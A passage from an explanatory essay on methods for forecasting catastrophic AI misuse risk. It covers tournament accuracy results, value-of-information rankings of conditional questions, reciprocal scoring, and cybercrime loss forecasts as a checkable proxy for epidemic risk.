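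Forecasters sometimes expected too much change as well as too little. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Raising every forecast of technological progress would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophes, so a government could not use these accuracy scores to decide whether to believe the worried forecasters or the sceptical ones.

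This may mean skill at short-term questions doesn't carry over to catastrophes, but 38 questions may also be too few to measure it well. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. With fewer questions, luck would hide part of any real relationship between accuracy and risk estimates.

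A correlation also shows only whether accurate people tend to give high or low estimates. If their skill carried over to catastrophes, one would expect them to agree more closely with one another. But the 15 people who best predicted Active Site's laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

The tournament's participants showed some skill on the early questions. They scored far better than a sample of educated members of the public, and their median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's. This supports using group medians, although a median can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares.

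Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A program that gave every epidemic a zero chance would have a perfect quadratic score until the first epidemic occurred. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the program would score only 0.000009 points a year worse, on average, than a forecaster who gave that exact probability. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on rare disasters without being able to warn anyone about them.

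The time span may be a smaller obstacle for the misuse surveys than for the tournament. McCaslin and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill concerns the next two years or less, while the tournament looked ahead to 2100. The 2025 survey looked only to 2028. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that better forecasts would be worth having even if they helped only with planning one to five years ahead. The 2028 epidemic forecast falls within that range, but it concerns a much rarer event than those forecasters are usually tested on.

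### Finding early questions that would change people's minds

Researchers can look for early events that bear on the catastrophe itself, instead of judging people by their accuracy on unrelated questions. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events that would change that estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with stated deadlines. A conditional tree arranges such questions in branches, with a new risk estimate for each combination of answers.

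To rank the questions, they calculated each one's value of information, the improvement a forecaster expects in their own logarithmic score from learning the answer. Here is the calculation for Ada, the invented forecaster with a 0.3% baseline for the epidemic and a 10% chance of AI matching the virologists:

| What Ada has learned | Chance of learning it | Her risk estimate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
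| Nothing yet | | 0.3% | 0.0204 |
| AI matches the team | 10% | 1.5% | 0.0779 |
| AI does not match the team | 90% | 0.17% | 0.0123 |

In the first row, Ada expects a penalty of 5.81 with probability 0.3% and of 0.003 with probability 99.7%, which averages 0.0204. The penalty is higher if AI matches the team because she is then less sure that there will be no epidemic. Before she knows the answer, her expected penalty after learning it is:

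10% × 0.0779 + 90% × 0.0123 ≈ 0.0189

The question is therefore worth 0.0204 − 0.0189, or about 0.0015 points. Learning for certain whether the epidemic would happen would be worth the full 0.0204, so the virology test gives her about 7.5% of the maximum. A percentage allows a fairer comparison between people with very different baselines, since someone who is already almost certain has few points to gain.

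McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to judge some of the questions in this way. On average, those that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions with similar deadlines on forecasting websites. One, which concerned misuse directly, would resolve positively if, by 2030, most of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists thought it would be possible within 70 years to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and at least 30% thought it would probably cost less than $5 million.

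The superforecasters gave that result a 39% chance, and on average it would multiply their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 1.9. For five experts who were already worried about AI, it would lower the average estimate to about 0.8 times its previous level. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar division in its earlier exercise with worried and sceptical forecasters. It reports that the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI, while the worried group cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intended.

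One person's answer could also determine a question's ranking. The superforecasters' highest-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like bank accounts or elections. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer accounted for most of the question's high average.

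A more basic limitation is that these values depend entirely on the forecaster's own beliefs. If Ada is wrong to think that a match with the virologists would raise the risk to 1.5%, the calculation still rates the question as informative, because it measures how much the answer would change her mind, whether or not it should. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Some of their superforecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, in which the risk from cases where the condition came true exceeded their baseline for the total risk.

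They suggest asking participants for new estimates after the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether the estimates change as the trees predicted. That comparison could be hard to interpret because some baseline estimates change for other reasons. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. News or working through the scenarios may have persuaded them. If estimates rose fourfold after 2030, researchers would need a comparison group to know how much of the rise came from learning the answers to the questions.

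### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Another approach scores forecasts without using the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. Organisers could pay the prize as soon as the forecasts were in, and could score conditional forecasts even if their conditions never came true.

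Rewarding people who can't confer for giving the same answer is meant to lead them to the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer becomes the natural choice. Karger and colleagues show with an example why this can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If each expects the other two to give a particular answer, none of them can gain by giving a different one, even if the expected answer is zero.

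The remedy is to include someone who always does the careful work. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will, they can win only by doing it too. But this assumes that people who work carefully will all reach the same number, which is doubtful for epidemics, where informed people's estimates differ widely.

Suppose two panels both settle on a yearly risk of 0.3%, and one member finds good reasons to think it is 1.5%. If she states 1.5%, she is certain to lose 0.000144, her squared distance from the other panel's median, even if she is right. A forecaster scored on outcomes would lose the same amount on average for stating 1.5% when the true risk was 0.3%. To win the prize, she has to predict what the other panel believes, and the Institute's published baseline of 0.3% would be an easy guess.

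Karger and colleagues address the problem of information that only one person has found. In a team of 50 who share what they learn, if each member has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. A forecaster can therefore expect the other team to know it too. This argument doesn't cover mistakes that both teams share. In their mathematical model, each person's research is equally likely to err in either direction, so errors tend to cancel out. But if everyone has read the same misleading studies, they can all be wrong by the same amount and still win.

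The researchers also recruited 1,284 people online for an experiment in forecasting things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and awarded a third group's prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which took account of the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the one rewarded for matching the panel.

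But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were predicting answers that were already closely tied to the truth. A panel forecasting an epidemic would have no such outcome to be scored against. The experiment is good evidence that people put in effort when their score depends on other people's answers, but much weaker evidence that they would find the right answer about a catastrophe.

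The method may help conditional forecasts most by making new kinds of questions possible. Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster who believes masks save lives might still expect *more* Covid deaths if a government requires them, because governments are more likely to require masks in a bad outbreak. They instead asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to suppose that a policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. Researchers could likewise ask forecasters to suppose that a model suddenly gained expert virology skills and nothing else changed. That would separate the effect of the skills from the worry that they are a sign of fast AI progress, but there would still be no way to check the answer.

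### Cyber misuse as a test

Cybercrime is common enough that forecasts about it can be checked against real outcomes. In SaferAI's pilot, experts thought the AI models of early 2025 might raise a criminal group's chance of completing one step of an attack from 25% to as much as 35%. If the true chance were 35%, the results of about 90 comparable attempts would typically favor that figure over 25% by ten to one. That many attempts could happen within weeks, whereas testing the epidemic forecasts would take 190 years without an epidemic.

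However, the record would have to include failed attempts, which victims may never notice. Investigators would also need to know which model the criminals used, because the experts' forecasts depended on the hardest task that model could solve. They couldn't tell from a count of successful attacks alone whether AI made each attempt more likely to succeed or led criminals to try more often.

The yearly losses that cybercrime victims report to the FBI are easier to check. The table compares the LEAP panel's median expert forecasts with a simple extension of the growth from 2022 to 2025.

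| Year | Slow AI progress | Same growth as in 2022–2025 | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $26 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $42 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $84 billion | $70 billion |

A total of $26 billion for 2026 would be close to the slow forecast, but extending the trend gives the same figure without any view about AI. In the 2022 tournament, even the group median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The figures for 2031 offer a better test, because the experts expect growth to slow even if AI progress is rapid. If reported losses reach $84 billion that year, both conditional forecasts will have been too low.

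A total somewhere between the two forecasts would be harder to interpret. The FBI's figure depends on how many victims report their losses and how well banks and companies defend themselves, and it includes many crimes that don't involve AI. Researchers also won't see what losses would have been if AI had progressed at a different pace, so they can't directly measure AI's effect.

Even accurate cyber forecasts would support only part of a forecast about epidemics. They could show that the forecaster understands how quickly criminals adopt new models and whether benchmark scores reflect how much practical help a model gives. But many criminals have an obvious financial reason to attack companies, while very few people want to start an epidemic. The number who would try to start one is the largest uncertainty in Righetti's model. A cyberattack on the scale of a national disaster would also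 be rare, so its probability would be nearly as hard to check as an epidemic's.

Researchers could use questions about cyberattacks to build longer records for the people who forecast biological risk. They could ask about different industries, countries and kinds of attack, and reach 100 questions much sooner than with epidemics. But one new model or widespread software flaw could affect many of the answers at once, so 100 questions about the same year would provide much less evidence of skill than 100 unrelated ones.
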